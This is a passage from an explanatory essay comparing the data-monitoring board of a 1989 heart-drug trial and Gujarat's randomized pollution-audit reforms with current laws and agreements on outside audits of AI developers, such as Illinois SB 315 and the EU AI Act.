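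Statisticians can set the boundary by treating the chance of a false alarm as a budget. In the heart trial, the board allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding harm. It planned to keep half of this budget for the end of the trial and to spend the rest as sudden deaths and cardiac arrests accumulated:

budget spent = 0.0125 × (events so far / events expected)

After 22 of the 425 expected events, a result would cross the board's boundary only if chance alone would produce one that extreme in fewer than about one trial in 1,500.

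To compare the results with the boundary, statisticians convert them to a score. With two groups of equal size, it is roughly:

score = (events on drug − events on placebo) / √(total events)

If the drug does nothing, the score exceeds 2 only about 2% of the time. The scores in the heart trial were:

| Count | Events on drug | Events on placebo | Score | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw it | 19 | 3 | 3.43 | 3.22 |
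| September 1988, with late reports added | 22 | 10 | about 2.1 | about 3.1 |
| April 1989 | 35 | 13 | 3.22 | 2.97 |

Crossing the boundary did not stop the trial automatically. DeMets and Friedman write that the board called the boundary for harm "advisory" because members did not want it to bind them. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, likewise advise boards to treat such boundaries as one piece of evidence among several. A board also only makes recommendations to the trial's sponsor, who makes the decision and almost always agrees.

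### What the board did with the results

In September 1988 the board saw the results for two groups labeled X and Y. To stay objective, its members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. They decided to continue the trial whichever group was on placebo, and planned to meet again in six months. Accounts differ on whether the boundary was already in force, but the result would have crossed it.

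According to the University of Washington slides, hiding the labels made the board less objective, because members had to rely on their expectations about which group was which. That criticism is plausible, but if the board had stopped the trial in September, it would have acted on evidence that soon weakened. Some hospitals had not yet reported all their deaths, and the complete count was well inside the boundary. DeMets and Friedman warn that doctors may not change their practice if a trial ends before its results are convincing. But while the trial continued, between the complete September count and April, there were 13 more events among patients on the drugs and three more among those on placebo.

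The trial's coordinating center continued its monthly counts, and in late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the results had become more extreme. On March 2 the board learned that the group with more deaths was the one taking the drugs. It asked staff to verify the treatment codes and look for unreported deaths. Staff also tested the pills for mislabeling, checked whether the two groups had been alike at the start, and looked for signs that the harm affected only one kind of patient. Insiders often raise objections like these to unwelcome numbers, and here staff were able to answer them in six weeks. Unlike TEPCO's referral of the tsunami estimate, the checks ended on a fixed date, when the board had to meet and decide what to recommend.

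At that meeting, on April 16 and 17, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The sponsor heard the same day, and drug regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden heard soon afterward. The *Preliminary report* (1989) listed 56 deaths among 730 patients on the two drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The final count, published in 1991, was 56 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 25 among 743 on placebo. Including patients whom doctors revived after their hearts had stopped, seven on the drugs and one on placebo, the totals were 63 and 26.

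The board let the trial of moricizine continue because the few results so far slightly favored it. But it made harm easier to establish by raising the accepted chance of a false alarm to 5%. It also gave half of the patients a placebo during the first two weeks of treatment. Everyone in the original trial had taken a drug during those weeks, so there was no placebo group to compare early deaths with. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine had died suddenly in their first two weeks, against three on placebo, and the board ended the trial.

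*Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that medical guidelines have since extended the warning to related drugs and other heart conditions without relevant data.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. An auditor measured a plant's pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state's pollution control board. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

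Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the pollution board's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one group under the old rules. For the other, they made four changes:

| | Old rules | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | Researchers assigned one at random |
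| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A common fund paid 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Little oversight | Engineers remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit, where few people would question them, for 73% of plants, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

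The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. However, the improvement was incomplete, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the independent measurements.

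Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Some of the changes would probably fail alone. An auditor whom the plant can replace has a reason to please it even if someone else sets the fee, and a randomly assigned auditor whom nobody checks could take a bribe.

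### Why the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at plants in the comparison group. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% fall. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

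The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties once reports were honest. The pollution board threatened closure or cut off electricity less than 10% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

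The pollution board was also under pressure to use the reports. Manufacturers had asked the High Court to end the audits, complaining that the board never acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the board to follow up on the reports, so that the data "does not collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

Plants could still avoid or influence an audit. About 30% filed no report in a given year under either set of rules. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to file. Plants also knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Over a longer period, the engineers who checked the auditors might have begun to collude with them.

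Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither plants nor officials could choose them. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, attributes the change partly to broad agreement among officials, plants and auditors that the old system was failing. NASA's managers and TEPCO's executives did not agree with their critics in this way. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports whether the audits have stayed accurate since 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

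### What the two arrangements had in common

In both cases, the people who wanted a favorable result did not control the evaluator. A government agency paid for the heart trial, and the board's members came from outside it. The plants in Gujarat could no longer choose their auditors. The banks that hired Clayton still chose their own reviewer, and METR needed Anthropic's consent for access.

The results also went to someone with authority to act. The heart trial's board reported to the sponsor, which could stop the drugs, and Gujarat's auditors reported to officials who could close a plant. Clayton's findings, however, went only to the bank that had ordered them.

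People had at least partly settled in advance how to respond to a bad result. The heart trial had its boundary, and Gujarat's pollution board had a record of punishing severe violations severely. Neither response was automatic, but both made a bad result hard to ignore. Once the score crossed the boundary, anyone who wanted to keep giving patients the drugs would have had to explain why. A Gujarat plant with a closure notice had to fix the violation to stay open. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch felt they had to prove the danger.

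A limit set in advance works only if insiders cannot quietly change how they measure against it, as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did. The heart trial's boundary for harm also changed. Fewer patients on placebo were dying than expected, so by April 1989 the expected number of events had fallen from 425 to 300, which lowered the boundary. But the result would also have crossed the boundary based on 425 events, about 3.1.

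### How the rules for AI compare

Five sets of rules or promises now bear on outside findings about AI models. None of them makes a developer stop automatically when an evaluator reports a problem:

| Rule | Who chooses the outside evaluator | Does an adverse finding oblige anyone to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Someone must publish it; the state may seek a fine |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | No, but the state may fine a developer for breaking its own safety plan |
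| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No automatic duty to stop |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for its own evaluations | The developer must reduce serious risks; the Commission may intervene |
| White House accord | The developer hires the auditor | No legal duty, because the accord is voluntary |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and the annual audits begin in 2028. Developers of the most advanced models must be audited if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. They must hire the auditor themselves (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

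The law has safeguards that Clayton and METR lacked. Auditors must get all the material they need, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The technology supplier Carahsoft writes that auditors cannot have any financial interest in the developer, and that a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. State officials also receive the results, so a developer cannot keep an unfavorable audit to itself.

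But a developer that hires its own auditor can also choose not to rehire it. Gujarat's old system had the same weakness, despite its certification rules and limits on repeat audits. AI auditors may have more to lose from a false report than Gujarat's did, since there are few of them and the public will see some of their work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation matters more in markets with few auditors, but add that recent American experience shows reputation is not enough without oversight.

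The audit is also limited in scope. Auditors must judge whether a developer follows its published safety framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass, much as a risky loan could pass Clayton's review if the lender's guidelines were lax. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists duties to give auditors access and to report, keep and publish the results, but mentions no duty to withdraw a model after a bad audit.

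The attorney general may seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that earns $500 million a year, $1 million is less than one day's revenue. If delaying a model costs more than the fine, the fine alone gives the company little reason to wait.

An annual audit may also come too late to affect a release. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within a five-month period in 2026. Developers must publish a report before they release a new model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. This makes them give reasons for going ahead, but nobody outside the company has to accept those reasons before the release.

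According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors, though developers would still hire them. Licensing could exclude incompetent auditors, but Gujarat certified its auditors and 29% of their readings still falsely showed compliance. Random assignment would address the conflict of interest more directly. Duflo and colleagues suggest keeping an assigned auditor for more than a year where the work is complex, because learning a client's business is expensive.

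California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Akerman, neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow those frameworks. An outside evaluator may still find a problem, but only if the developer agrees to the test or the evaluator can use the public version of the model.

California can fine a developer for failing to comply with its own framework. So if a developer's framework promises to delay any model that exceeds a certain threshold, a finding that a model exceeds it could have legal consequences. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This requirement discourages quiet changes like those JPMorgan made to its risk model, though a company can still openly weaken a promise.

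**The White House accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the companies must hire their auditors. The accord is voluntary, and a company could legally ignore its auditor, but it might lose the trust of the government, which is a customer and a regulator.

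**The European Union.** Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the strongest powers of the five. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so the developer does not choose the evaluator. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about large-scale risks, the Commission may ask the developer to reduce them. It may also restrict the model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher. Losing access to the European market could cost a company far more.

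The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks, so a credible adverse finding could oblige a developer to act before the Commission intervenes. The Commission may intervene but does not have to. Gujarat's pollution board also had the power to close plants, but manufacturers complained that it had done nothing with the audit reports until a court ordered it to use them.
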